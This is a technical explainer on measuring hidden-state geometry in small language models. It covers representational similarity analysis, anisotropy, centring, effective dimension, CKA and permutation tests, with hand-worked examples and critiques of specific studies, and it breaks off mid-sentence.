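# Representational similarity analysis and anisotropy as measures of internal geometry in small language models

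## How hidden-state geometry is measured

A language model is a neural network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) and transforms them layer by layer to predict what comes next. The distances and angles between the vectors for different texts make up the model's internal geometry. Research on small language models, which have up to about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), often uses two measures of this geometry. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the geometry of one system with that of another. Anisotropy is the degree to which all of a single model's vectors point in the same direction, regardless of the text.

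RSA comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed it as a way to relate brain recordings to computational models, whose units have no natural correspondence with the channels of a brain scanner. Comparing two language models poses much the same problem, because their units don't naturally correspond either.

Safety researchers use these measures mainly to judge whether a finding on one model carries over to others and to find out what later training changes inside a model. Whether findings carry over matters because researchers do much of their work on small open models, which anyone can download to inspect the vectors. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, argues that if different models arrange emotion concepts alike, there is a defensible basis for transferring interpretability tools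 and safety interventions from one model to another, and that if they do not, researchers should know before they try. To study the effects of later training, Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, compared versions of Google's Gemma 2 from before and after that training.

### From text to hidden states

A model first splits text into tokens, which are roughly words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has a row in an embedding matrix of size $V \times d$, where $V$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the model's width, the length of its vectors. In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) put $V$ at 50,000 to 100,000 for many models. They studied two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, which share a vocabulary of 50,688 entries.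 Of these, 28,000 are whole words or beginnings of words.

At this stage "bank" has the same vector in every sentence. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, then combines information from a token and the tokens before it and adds the resulting update to the token's vector, so the vector comes to depend on the preceding text. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Among the models in Jeong's comparison, Gemma-3 1B has 26 layers and a width of 1,152, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. A passage of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 hidden states in the Llama model, each with 4,096 numbers.

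Developers often release a small model as both a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned model, which starts from the base model's weights and is trained further to follow requests. This further training uses worked examples, preferences between answers, or both. Because the two versions share an architecture and most of their training, comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the added training.

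RSA needs one vector per item, but a model produces many for each passage. Jeong takes the hidden state of the passage's final token. Hollowell averages over all tokens from the fiftieth onward. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026), a study of how models settle on answers, uses the last position of the prompt, just before the answer begins. The extraction protocol consists of the texts, the token position, the layer, the numerical precision and any averaging or centring (a step explained below). Two studies of the same model that use different protocols measure slightly different things.

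### Why distances and not coordinates

The obvious way to compare two models would be to line up their vectors number by number. For Gemma-3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B this fails at once, because one vector has 1,152 entries and the other 4,096. It fails for models of equal width too. Renumber the coordinates of a model's hidden states, rearrange its weights to match, and every output stays the same, so nothing in training ties a particular coordinate to a particular role. Coordinate 700 in one model has no counterpart in another that started from different random weights. (A base model and its tuned version are an exception, since tuning begins from the base weights and the axes largely carry over.)

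One remedy is to fit a map from one space to the other. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, note that such maps can be hard to establish and generally need a separate set of data. A flexible map may also match unrelated representations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved a precise version of this for similarity scores that ignore all invertible linear transformations, including stretching and shearing as well as rotation. Such a score is the same for every representation if the vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are items and the items are linearly independent. It therefore can't be used to compare representations in Jeong's smallest model, where there are 21 items and 1,152 coordinates.

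Kornblith and colleagues argue that a score should not change under rotation, reflection or uniform rescaling, but should change under unequal stretching. Distances between items fit that requirement. Rotation leaves every distance unchanged, and uniform rescaling multiplies all Euclidean distances by the same constant. The number of coordinates in the vectors doesn't matter either, since the distance between "afraid" and "calm" is a single number in a model of any width.

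### The steps of representational similarity analysis

Choose $n$ items, which may be words, sentences or concepts, and run all of them through both models. Let $x_i$ be the first model's vector for item $i$. The representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM, is the $n \times n$ table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$. With cosine distance, the entry is

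$$D_{ij} = 1 - \cos(x_i, x_j) = 1 - \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}.$$

Cosine distance equals 0 when two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Neuroscientists have often preferred correlation distance, which is 1 minus the Pearson correlation across coordinates. It equals the cosine distance after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries, which removes the overall level of activity. Euclidean distance, $\|x_i - x_j\|$, reflects differences in vector length, which cosine distance ignores. Some researchers fill the table with similarities instead of distances, and Jeong's paper uses both descriptions. This choice does not affect the RSA score as long as both tables follow the same convention.

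The table is symmetric and has zeros down its diagonal, because every item is at distance zero from itself. All the information is therefore in the upper triangle, which has $m = n(n-1)/2$ entries, or 210 for Jeong's 21 emotions and 14,535 for Hollowell's 171. The diagonal has to be excluded from the comparison because its zeros are the smallest entries in both tables, and including them makes any two tables look alike. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* shows by simulation that this mistake can produce convincing correlations between unrelated data.

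Write the two upper triangles as lists $u$ and $v$, in the same order of pairs. The RSA score is usually Spearman's rho, the Pearson correlation between the ranks of the entries:

$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{rank}(u),\ \mathrm{rank}(v)\big).$$

A score of 1 means both models order all pairs of items identically, from closest to farthest, and a score near 0 means one ordering does not help predict the other. Kriegeskorte and Kievit recommend comparing ranks when there is no reason to assume a linear relation between the two sets of distances. This is often the case for language models, since one model's cosine distances may all lie below 0.02 while another's range from 0 to 1.5.

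Each of the 21 vectors enters 20 of the 210 distances, so the distances are not independent and the textbook p-value for a correlation is wrong. To test whether a score is larger than chance, researchers usually build a permutation null. They shuffle the item labels of one table and recompute the correlation, repeat this thousands of times, and see where the real score falls among the shuffled ones.

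The second table can come from something other than a language model. Papadimitriou and Prince built one from parts of speech, with distance 0 between two words of the same class and 1 otherwise. They used Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, to compare it with the embedding distances of OLMo 7B and Pythia 12B at successive points in training. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, compared small GPT-2 models with recordings from people reading the same sentences. This breadth is the method's main attraction. Its main drawback is that a single number summarises hundreds or thousands of distances, so a moderate score can come from slight disagreement everywhere or large disagreement about a few items.

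### Anisotropy

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two vectors with random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. If a model's hidden states spread evenly over all directions, the cosine between the states of two unrelated texts would average about 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this average for three early language models, among them GPT-2, whose last layer came close to 1. For $N$ hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_N$ from unrelated inputs,

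$$A = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(h_i, h_j).$$

This is the anisotropy of a layer. When it is high, the states occupy a narrow cone around one shared direction.

Ethayarajh used the average cosine similarity between unrelated words as a baseline for judging how much context changes a word's vector, and the reasoning still applies. For example, two uses of the same word might have a cosine similarity of 0.95. If unrelated words average 0, the surrounding sentence has hardly changed the word's vector. But if unrelated words average 0.99, the two uses are less similar than an average pair of unrelated words, so context has changed the vector a great deal.

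Studies differ more in what they sample than in the formula they use. Ethayarajh drew 1,000 word occurrences per layer. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) averages across 5,000 random pairs of hidden states. Jeong uses twenty short neutral sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France", which give 190 pairs. Twenty sentences of similar length and form probably have more similar states than words from random places in a corpus, so a difference of a few hundredths between two studies means little.

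The cone arises mostly because the hidden states form a cloud centred away from the origin. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares this offset with the spread of the cloud, using the average state of each word type as a point. In GPT-2's last layer, the typical point is only about 0.3 times as far from the centre of the cloud as the centre is from the origin. In the deeper layers of Gemma 2, the ratio is 0.6 to 0.7. Some researchers measure the offset directly by dividing the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports this mean-norm ratio alongside the mean cosine, and finds that the ratio is above 0.92 at every layer of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model for writing programs.

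### Centring, with an example worked by hand

If an offset is the trouble, subtracting it is the natural response. Centring replaces each vector by its difference from the average:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i - \bar{x}, \qquad \bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k.$$

It should not be confused with the subtraction inside correlation distance, which removes from each vector the average of that vector's own coordinates.

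Four vectors in three dimensions illustrate the effect: $a = (10, 1, 0)$, $b = (10, 0, 1)$, $c = (10, -1, 0)$ and $d = (10, 0, -1)$. They are the corners of a small square centred ten units from the origin. Each has squared length 101. The dot product is 100 for the four pairs of neighbouring corners ($ab$, $bc$, $cd$, $da$) and 99 for the two pairs of opposite corners ($ac$, $bd$). The cosines are therefore $100/101 \approx 0.990$ and $99/101 \approx 0.980$. Their mean over the six pairs is about 0.987, which would usually be read as extreme anisotropy.

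The average vector is $(10, 0, 0)$. Subtracting it leaves $(0,1,0)$, $(0,0,1)$, $(0,-1,0)$ and $(0,0,-1)$. Neighbouring corners now have cosine 0 and opposite corners have cosine $-1$, so the mean cosine over the six pairs is $-2/6 = -1/3$.

| Quantity | Original vectors | Centred vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise cosine | 0.987 | −0.333 |
| Cosine distance, neighbouring corners | 0.0099 | 1 |
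| Cosine distance, opposite corners | 0.0198 | 2 |
| RDM spread | 0.0047 | 0.471 |
| Participation ratio | 1.02 | 2 |

Anisotropy has gone from nearly its maximum to below zero, but opposite corners are still farther apart than neighbouring ones. Because the square is symmetric, the six distances keep their rank order, so Spearman's rho between the two RDMs is exactly 1. With real hidden states, centring can reorder cosine distances by an amount that depends on the data.

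Results also depend on which mean a study subtracts, and from which vectors. Jeong subtracts the mean of the 21 emotion averages, and Hollowell subtracts the mean over a whole corpus of emotional stories. Both then compare the centred vectors, but Jeong calculates anisotropy from the uncentred states of the neutral sentences. A model can therefore have an anisotropy near 1 while its emotion concepts are well separated in the RDM, because the two measures are computed from different sets of vectors.

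### Spread, effective dimension and centred kernel alignment

The last two rows of the table are further descriptions of a single model. RDM spread is the standard deviation of the off-diagonal distances,

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big(D_{ij} - \bar{D}\big)^2},$$

where $\bar{D}$ is their mean. A small spread means that all pairs of items are about equally far apart, so that the table has little contrast. Spearman's rho takes no account of this, since ranks exist however small the differences behind them. In the example the spread grows by a factor of 101 with centring while the ranks stay put.

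Effective dimension is the number of directions that carry most of the variation among the vectors. The common estimate is the participation ratio. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which give the variance along each of its principal directions, then

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

With $k$ equal eigenvalues and the rest zero, the ratio is $k$. If one of the $k$ shrinks a little, the ratio falls to between $k-1$ and $k$, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of matrix rank. The ratio ranges from 1 to $d$, but a sample of $n$ centred vectors gives at most $n-1$. Among Parra's models, all of width 768, those trained on children's stories reached about 26 effective dimensions on a set of English sentences, while those trained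 on machine code reached only two or three.

The covariance matrix is computed from centred vectors. Without centring, the offset common to all the vectors produces one very large eigenvalue. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which applies the ratio to the diversity of model outputs, centres its vectors for this reason. In the four-vector example, the uncentred eigenvalues are in proportion 400 : 2 : 2 and the ratio is 1.02. After centring, the ratio is 2, which is correct for a flat square.

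Anisotropy and effective dimension are different properties, though both suggest vectors crowded into a small part of the space. Holmström and colleagues measure effective dimension by counting the principal components needed to cover 98% of the variance. The mean cosine between random hidden states is 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, but at the layer where each model's languages overlap most, covering that variance takes 3,477 components in OPT-6.7B and only 2 in Qwen3-8B. Both models' hidden states lie far from the origin relative to their spread, which keeps the cosines high regardless of how many directions the states vary in.

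Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, returns to comparisons between two systems. Put the centred vectors of the two models into matrices $X$ and $Y$, one row per item. Linear CKA, the version that Kornblith and colleagues use by default, is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{S_{XY}}{\sqrt{S_{XX}\, S_{YY}}}, \qquad S_{AB} = \|A^\top B\|_F^2,$$

where $A$ and $B$ each stand for $X$ or $Y$, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The same number comes from building two item-by-item tables of dot products, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, and taking the cosine between them as if each were one long vector. It lies between 0 and 1.

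CKA is closely related to RSA but uses inner products instead of distances. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) cites a proof that the two become equivalent once RSA includes an extra centring step. That equivalence does not hold for the rank-based RSA common in work on language models. CKA weights each entry by its size, so a few directions with very large variance can dominate the score, whereas Spearman's rho weights every pair of items equally.

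The four original vectors and their centred versions have a CKA of 1 because the formula centres both sets before comparing them. Without this centring, the same formula gives about 0.007.

### Layer profiles and depth

Each of these quantities is computed at a single layer. Plotting them layer by layer gives a layer profile, which can show, for instance, anisotropy rising towards the output. To compare a 26-layer model with a 46-layer one, researchers express depth as a percentage of the model's layers.

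Papers number layers and measure depth slightly differently, which can mislead readers. Ethayarajh uses layer 0 for the input, before any computation in context. Hollowell uses it for the residual stream after the first transformer block and defines depth as the layer's index divided by the number of layers, so layer 23 of 46 is at 50% even though 24 blocks have run. *The Shape of Wisdom* defines depth as the share of layers that a state has passed through, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output, which would put the same state at 52%. These two measures of depth always differ by one layer, or about 4 percentage points in a 26-layer model and 8 in a 12-layer one. Jeong notes that software libraries also differ, with the state after a given block having an index one higher in the Hugging Face library than in TransformerLens, a common tool for inspecting models.

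Many comparisons use one chosen layer instead of the whole profile. Before measuring, Hollowell chose the layer at two-thirds of depth, which is layer 17 in the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. Jeong searched all layers of each model for the one where the 21 centred emotion vectors had the lowest mean cosine, and the selected layers ranged from 25% to 58% of depth. A fixed fraction is harder to tune towards a desired result, but it may compare two models at different stages of their processing. A search adapts to each model, but a difference between two RDMs may then come partly from the search having selected different depths.

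## What follows from the formulas alone

Some properties of RSA and anisotropy hold for every model because they follow from the definitions. Several published interpretations of small models depend on these properties, so this report covers them before the measurements. Derivations below without a citation are original.

### Rescaling an RDM changes nothing

Suppose one model's cosine distances all lie near 0.003 and another's near 0.4. It seems sensible to put the two RDMs on a common footing before correlating them. Jeong tried this in a pilot analysis, with the formula

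$$D'_{ij} = \frac{D_{ij} - (1 - A)}{s},$$

where $A$ is the model's anisotropy and $s$ its RDM spread. Jeong then noticed that the RSA score stays exactly the same. Spearman's rho depends only on ranks, and subtracting a constant or dividing by a positive one leaves the ranks alone. For example, distances of 0.002, 0.005 and 0.011 in a model with an anisotropy of 0.997 become −0.27, 0.53 and 2.14, in the same order.

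Pearson's correlation doesn't change either. If $u' = a + bu$ and $v' = c + ev$, with $b$ and $e$ positive, the covariance and the product of the standard deviations are both multiplied by $be$, which cancels. Any linear adjustment of each RDM on its own, including z-scoring, is therefore useless for this purpose.

Jeong suggests that a nonlinear transformation of the entries could change the result. It could change Pearson's correlation, but it changes Spearman's rho only if it alters the order of some distances. The obvious candidates, such as taking logarithms or converting cosines to angles, preserve that order.

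Comparing the tables by cosine instead of correlation would detect a shift. In *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) take the cosine between the two lists of distances without first subtracting their means, so that a distance of zero keeps its meaning. They simulated two candidate RDMs that grouped the items identically and differed only in the ratio of within-group to between-group distances. The cosine could tell the candidates apart, but correlation picked the right one half the time, which is chance, because it discards the zero point.

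Researchers can usefully change a rank correlation only by changing the vectors themselves. They can centre them, remove the leading principal components, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, or whiten them, which gives every direction equal variance. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), which applies whitening to tests for bias in word vectors, cites two findings as motivation for such corrections: Mu and Viswanath found dominant components in older word vectors, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate cosines in transformers. Centring removes only what all the items share, but the other corrections shrink or delete differences between items, possibly including those under study.

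Even centring can improve one comparison and worsen another. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a language model's distances among 169 demographic groups with survey data. At the layer it examined most closely, centring raised the correlation over all pairs from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered the correlation within each of the three types of group tested, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375. The study kept the uncentred vectors because its analysis used only the comparisons within types.

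### A shared mean plus variation

*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models anisotropy by writing each hidden state as a fixed vector plus random variation, $h_i = \mu + \varepsilon_i$. Let $\sigma^2$ be the average squared length of the variation. The dot product of two independent states averages $\|\mu\|^2$, because the terms containing $\varepsilon$ average to zero. The squared length of one state averages $\|\mu\|^2 + \sigma^2$. If the lengths don't differ much, dividing one by the other gives the anisotropy:

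$$A \approx \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \sigma^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\sigma}{\|\mu\|} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-A}{A}}.$$

| Anisotropy | Size of the variation, as a share of the mean's length | Average cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 33% | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 23% | 0.05 |
| 0.997 | 5.5% | 0.003 |

The demographic data in *Readable, Faithful, Used* are consistent with these formulas. The length of the average vector is 0.950 times the average vector length. Squaring that ratio gives an anisotropy of about 0.90 and predicts cosine distances of about 0.10, which matches the median the study measured.

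Since anisotropy is a ratio, it can rise while the states move farther apart. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* gives figures for GPT-2's word types. Across the layers, the length of their overall mean grows from 35 to 379, while a typical word's distance from that mean falls from about 0.8 to 0.3 of the mean's length. The absolute distance therefore grows from roughly 28 to 114. Under the formula, the anisotropy of these word averages rises from 0.61 early on to 0.92 at the end.

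Averaging over tokens raises anisotropy as well. Averaging $k$ independent states leaves $\mu$ unchanged but shrinks the variance to $\sigma^2/k$. If single tokens have an anisotropy of 0.5, averages of 50 independent tokens have an anisotropy of $50/51$, or about 0.98. Tokens in the same passage resemble one another, so the real increase is smaller, but averaging over tokens should still give higher anisotropy than using only the final token of the same texts.

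Centring removes the shared vector $\mu$ exactly, since $h_i - \bar h = \varepsilon_i - \bar\varepsilon$. High anisotropy therefore need not affect an RDM built from centred vectors. *Context Is King* (David and Fomin, 2026) centres its vectors for this reason before building RDMs. Jeong also centres the emotion vectors, but recommends treating RSA scores as unreliable when a model's anisotropy exceeds about 0.95, arguing that noise then dominates the RDM. The algebra does not support a threshold at that value.

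Rounding could distort the geometry. The 16-bit half-precision numbers in Jeong's study have 11 significant binary digits, so storing a hidden state moves it by at most one part in 2,048, or 0.05% of its length. At an anisotropy of 0.997, the highest in that study (the base version of Gemma-3 1B), the variation between hidden states is about 110 times as large. The real margin is narrower, because errors accumulate from layer to layer and hidden states for different emotions may differ less than those for unrelated sentences. With bfloat16, another 16-bit format that covers a wider range of magnitudes with less precision, rounding can reach 0.4% and the margin falls to about 14. In either format, rounding errors would have to build up a good deal before they swamped the geometry.

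Uncentred vectors are a different matter. When the offset is large, all the vectors are nearly parallel, and the angle between two of them is roughly their separation divided by $\|\mu\|$. For small angles, cosine distance is half the squared angle, so

$$1 - \cos(h_i, h_j) \approx \frac{\|\varepsilon_i^{\perp} - \varepsilon_j^{\perp}\|^2}{2\|\mu\|^2},$$

where $\perp$ marks the part of the variation at right angles to $\mu$. The cosine RDM of a strongly anisotropic model is thus very nearly an RDM of squared Euclidean distances. After centring, cosine distance compares directions from the centre and ignores length, which can reverse the order of pairs. Take $p = (100, 1, 0)$, $q = (100, 3, 0)$, $r = (100, 0, 1)$ and $t = (100, -4, -1)$, whose mean is $(100, 0, 0)$. Before centring, $p$ is closer to $r$ (0.0001) than to $q$ (0.0002). After centring, $p$ and $q$ point the same way and have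 distance 0, while $p$ and $r$ are at right angles and have distance 1.

Independent evidence also supports the model of a shared mean for *output embeddings*, the vectors a language model compares with its last hidden state to score each possible next token. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that Biś and colleagues found these vectors spread almost evenly around their centre, and attributed their anisotropy mainly to a common shift away from the origin. Hidden states are often less evenly spread. A few directions can still carry most of the variation after centring, as Holmström and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B, and then the lengths differ more and the formula for $A$ is less accurate.

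### The lowest possible mean cosine

Vectors can't all point away from one another. Scale $n$ vectors to unit length and add them up. The squared length of the sum is at least zero, and multiplying it out gives $n$ plus the cosines of all ordered pairs. Since there are $n(n-1)$ such pairs, their mean cosine is at least

$$-\frac{1}{n-1}.$$

For 21 vectors, the lowest possible mean cosine similarity between pairs is −0.05. If the vectors are centred and have equal length, the mean is always exactly −0.05. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves the equality from the fact that centred vectors sum to zero, so their squared lengths and the dot products between different vectors must cancel, however the vectors are arranged.

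Jeong chooses the layer with the lowest mean cosine among the centred emotion vectors and describes it as the one where the emotions are farthest apart. This identity implies that it need not be. The corners of a square centred on the origin have a mean cosine of −1/3. Four vectors that have collapsed onto two opposite points, two at each, have the same mean cosine, although half the distinctions between neighbours have vanished. The centred versions of $p$, $q$, $r$ and $t$ are four distinct vectors of unequal length with a mean cosine of −0.20, so Jeong's rule would select the collapsed set over them. The mean cosine is lowest when the vectors, scaled to unit length, sum to zero. Centred vectors of equal length always meet this condition, whether or not the layer separates the emotions.

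For this reason, *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* withdraws a piece of evidence from its authors' earlier report, which had taken a mean cosine near the floor as a sign that a model's classes formed a perfectly regular arrangement. The same caution applies to *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), where centring reduced the mean cosine among cluster centres in Pythia-160m from 0.362 to 0.002. This result is consistent with centres spread evenly around the origin, as the paper says, but almost any large set of centred vectors with similar lengths would also give a value near zero.

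*Beyond coauthorship* (2026) makes a related mistake with vectors for research papers. It subtracted the mean, removed the leading component and standardised the coordinates, and the median cosine fell from 0.833 to −0.010. The paper calls removing the leading component the decisive step, on the grounds that this component encodes the mean. But the first step had already removed the mean, and would probably have brought the typical cosine close to zero on its own.

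A better rule would use a quantity that the identity does not fix. Candidates include the smallest distance between any two emotions and the distance between emotions relative to the scatter among passages about the same emotion.

### What RDM spread measures

Jeong takes a large RDM spread as a sign that a model distinguishes emotions well. Random vectors give a useful baseline. Take two random directions in $k$ dimensions and turn the axes so that one of them lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the other vector's first coordinate. Its $k$ squared coordinates add up to 1, so each averages $1/k$, and the standard deviation of the cosine is

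$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

For random directions, the spread is therefore about 0.10 when $k = 100$ and about 0.33 when $k = 9$. Here $k$ is the number of dimensions the variation occupies, which can be far below the model's width. A larger spread may just mean that the variation occupies fewer dimensions.

For centred vectors of equal length the link is exact. Scale them to length 1. The squares of all their dot products, each vector's product with itself included, add up to $n^2/PR$, where $PR$ is the participation ratio. Removing the $n$ products of vectors with themselves, and allowing for the mean cosine of $-1/(n-1)$, leaves

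$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\left(\frac{n}{PR} - 1\right) - \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}.$$

The centred square has $n = 4$ and $PR = 2$, which gives $s^2 = 2/9$ and a spread of 0.471, as calculated earlier. For 21 items the formula gives these values:

| Effective dimensions | RDM spread |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.69 |

At 20, the maximum for 21 centred vectors, the spread is zero because every pair is equally far apart. At the other extreme, the four vectors that collapsed onto two points have a spread of 0.94, twice that of the square. So the largest spreads come from the crudest arrangements. A large spread might reflect a real feature, such as a sharp division between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, but it isn't evidence of finer distinctions. The relation is approximate for real emotion vectors because they differ in length.

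### 210 distances from 21 items

If a model places "afraid" unusually far from the other 20 emotions, the 20 distances involving it increase together. Diedrichsen and colleagues calculated the correlation between such distances in the simplest case, where the items do not truly differ and all carry equal, independent noise. In that case, two squared Euclidean distances have a correlation of 0.25 if they share an item and zero if they don't. With 21 items, each of the 210 distances shares an item with 38 others. The variance of the average distance is therefore $1 + 38 \times 0.25 = 10.5$ times what it would be if the distances were independent, so the average is only as precise as an average of 20 independent distances.

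The error from treating pairs as independent when correlating two RDMs depends on the pattern of distances. Suppose each item adds a fixed amount to all of its distances, so that the distance between items $i$ and $j$ is $a_i + a_j$ in one model and $b_i + b_j$ in the other. The Pearson correlation between the two RDMs then equals the correlation between the 21 values of $a$ and the 21 values of $b$. A correlation of 0.3 would have a p-value of about 0.00001 if the 210 pairs were independent, but its p-value is about 0.19 with 21 items, which contain all the information in the pairs.

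For this reason, Jeong does not give an ordinary p-value in the text, though one figure's heading still shows $7.7 \times 10^{-51}$. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) call it "a severe violation" to assume independence when the same item appears in so many pairs. Their 324 reasoning problems produce 52,326 distances, so the textbook formula would make almost any correlation look significant.

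The permutation null avoids the problem because shuffling the item labels reorders the rows and columns of one RDM together. If "afraid" and "calm" swap places, their distances move with them, so the shuffled RDM has the same geometry with the wrong labels. Yuan and Su used 1,000 such shuffles per test on five base models of 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. The correlation between a model's distances and a table marking which problems shared a reasoning concept peaked at only 0.10 to 0.20, but was significant in every model.

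The average score under this shuffling is exactly zero. Over all reorderings, each pair of items is equally likely to land on any other pair, so the average entry at every position is the overall mean $\bar v$. The means and standard deviations of the two lists never change, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{1}{m\, s_u s_v}\sum_{k=1}^{m} (u_k - \bar u)\big(\mathbb{E}[v_{\pi(k)}] - \bar v\big) = 0,$$

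where $\pi$ is the reordering, $m$ the number of pairs, and $s_u$ and $s_v$ the standard deviations. The argument works for ranks too, and so for Spearman's rho. CKA has no such guarantee, and its score for unrelated data rises with the width of the vectors. An average of zero doesn't make every chance score small, of course. In the example of remoteness, shuffled scores have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22.

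Very few items give too few reorderings for a permutation test. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) advise using at least seven items in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, since six allow only 720 reorderings, and their software requires 20 items. Symmetry further reduces the number of distinct reorderings. David and Fomin tested whether a model arranges the seven weekdays in a circle that follows an order given in the prompt. Seven days have 5,040 orderings, but every circle matches 14 of them, so the smallest p-value an exact test could give is 14/5,040, about 0.003.

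The test also assumes that the items are exchangeable, meaning that if the two tables were unrelated, any reordering would have been equally likely. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2011) examined failures of this assumption in Mantel's test, the same shuffling procedure, which is widely used in ecology. They simulated pairs of unrelated variables that each varied smoothly across a map, so that neighbouring sites had similar values of both. Shuffling the sites destroyed the smoothness in one variable and produced a null distribution that was too narrow. With 50 sites and the strongest smoothness they tried, a test meant to give 5% false positives gave 25% to 40%. The same problem can arise with passages fed to a language model. If two models both place passages partly by length or shared wording, a small p-value may reflect those properties and have little to do with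 emotion.

Shuffling also can't be used to test whether one RSA score is higher than another. It simulates two unrelated RDMs, but in a comparison of scores such as 0.92 and 0.98, both pairs are already known to be related. When there is no group of subjects to test across, Nili and colleagues recommend a bootstrap, which draws items with replacement many times and measures how much the difference between the scores varies. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) leaves out any distance between an item and its own duplicate. This matters when there are few items, because a redraw of 21 contains about ten such pairs on average, all with distance zero in both RDMs, and keeping them would push the correlation up.

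### Matching geometry, different function

RSA takes hidden states as its only input, so its score doesn't depend on what the rest of the model does with them. Suppose two models have identical hidden states at their last layer, and each multiplies them by an output matrix to score the possible next tokens. If one matrix is the negative of the other, the models rank the tokens in opposite orders, but their RSA and CKA scores at that layer are both 1.

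*The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves a version of this for further training. Two tasks can have identical hidden states and still require changes to the output layer that are at right angles, because the changes also depend on the model's errors. No measure that uses hidden states alone can detect the difference. Sweeney tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the word used as the correct label. Choosing the source of training data by hidden-state similarity then found the best one 20% of the time, no better than chance, while a method that also used the errors found it 66.7% of the time. The theorem concerns changes to the output layer, and Sweeney allows that similarity scores can help predict transfer in other conditions.

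In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) conclude that the choice of similarity measure matters little for small enough networks on hard enough tasks. They prove that if two networks match up to a linear map and a shift at two adjacent layers, and the task uses every unit in the earlier layer, then the individual units in that layer must also match. Their main theorems cover networks that alternate linear maps with simple activation functions, and nobody has shown that released language models are minimal in the required sense. An RSA score of 0.8 also doesn't establish the premise, because agreement on the rank order of distances doesn't show that a linear map connects the two sets of hidden states.

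## Tests on networks and data with a known answer

Researchers cannot check a similarity score for two released language models against the truth, because nobody knows how similar the models really are inside. To test a measure against a known answer, they generate unrelated data, train small networks on features they chose, or transform a representation in a known way.

### High scores from unrelated data

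Generate two sets of random vectors for the same $n$ items, each independently of the other. A good similarity score would be near 0. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA is well above 0 when the vectors are wide and the items few. If every coordinate has unit variance, the covariance between a coordinate in one set and a coordinate in the other averages zero, but its square averages $1/(n-1)$. The numerator of CKA is, up to a constant, the sum of these squares over all pairs of coordinates, which averages

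$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

for vectors of widths $d_x$ and $d_y$. Squares can't cancel one another, so more coordinates mean a larger sum. After division by the denominator, the chance level is of order $d/n$.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation for biased centered kernel alignment on random data. When both sets contain $n$ vectors of width $d$, it reduces to $d/(d+n+1)$. This gives 0.76 for 243 sentences and width 768, and 0.98 for 21 items and width 1,152, as with Jeong's emotions in Gemma-3 1B.

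These figures are too high for real hidden states, which don't vary equally in all directions. What matters is the effective dimension. Shuffle the items of one model, compute CKA, and average over every possible order. The result is exactly

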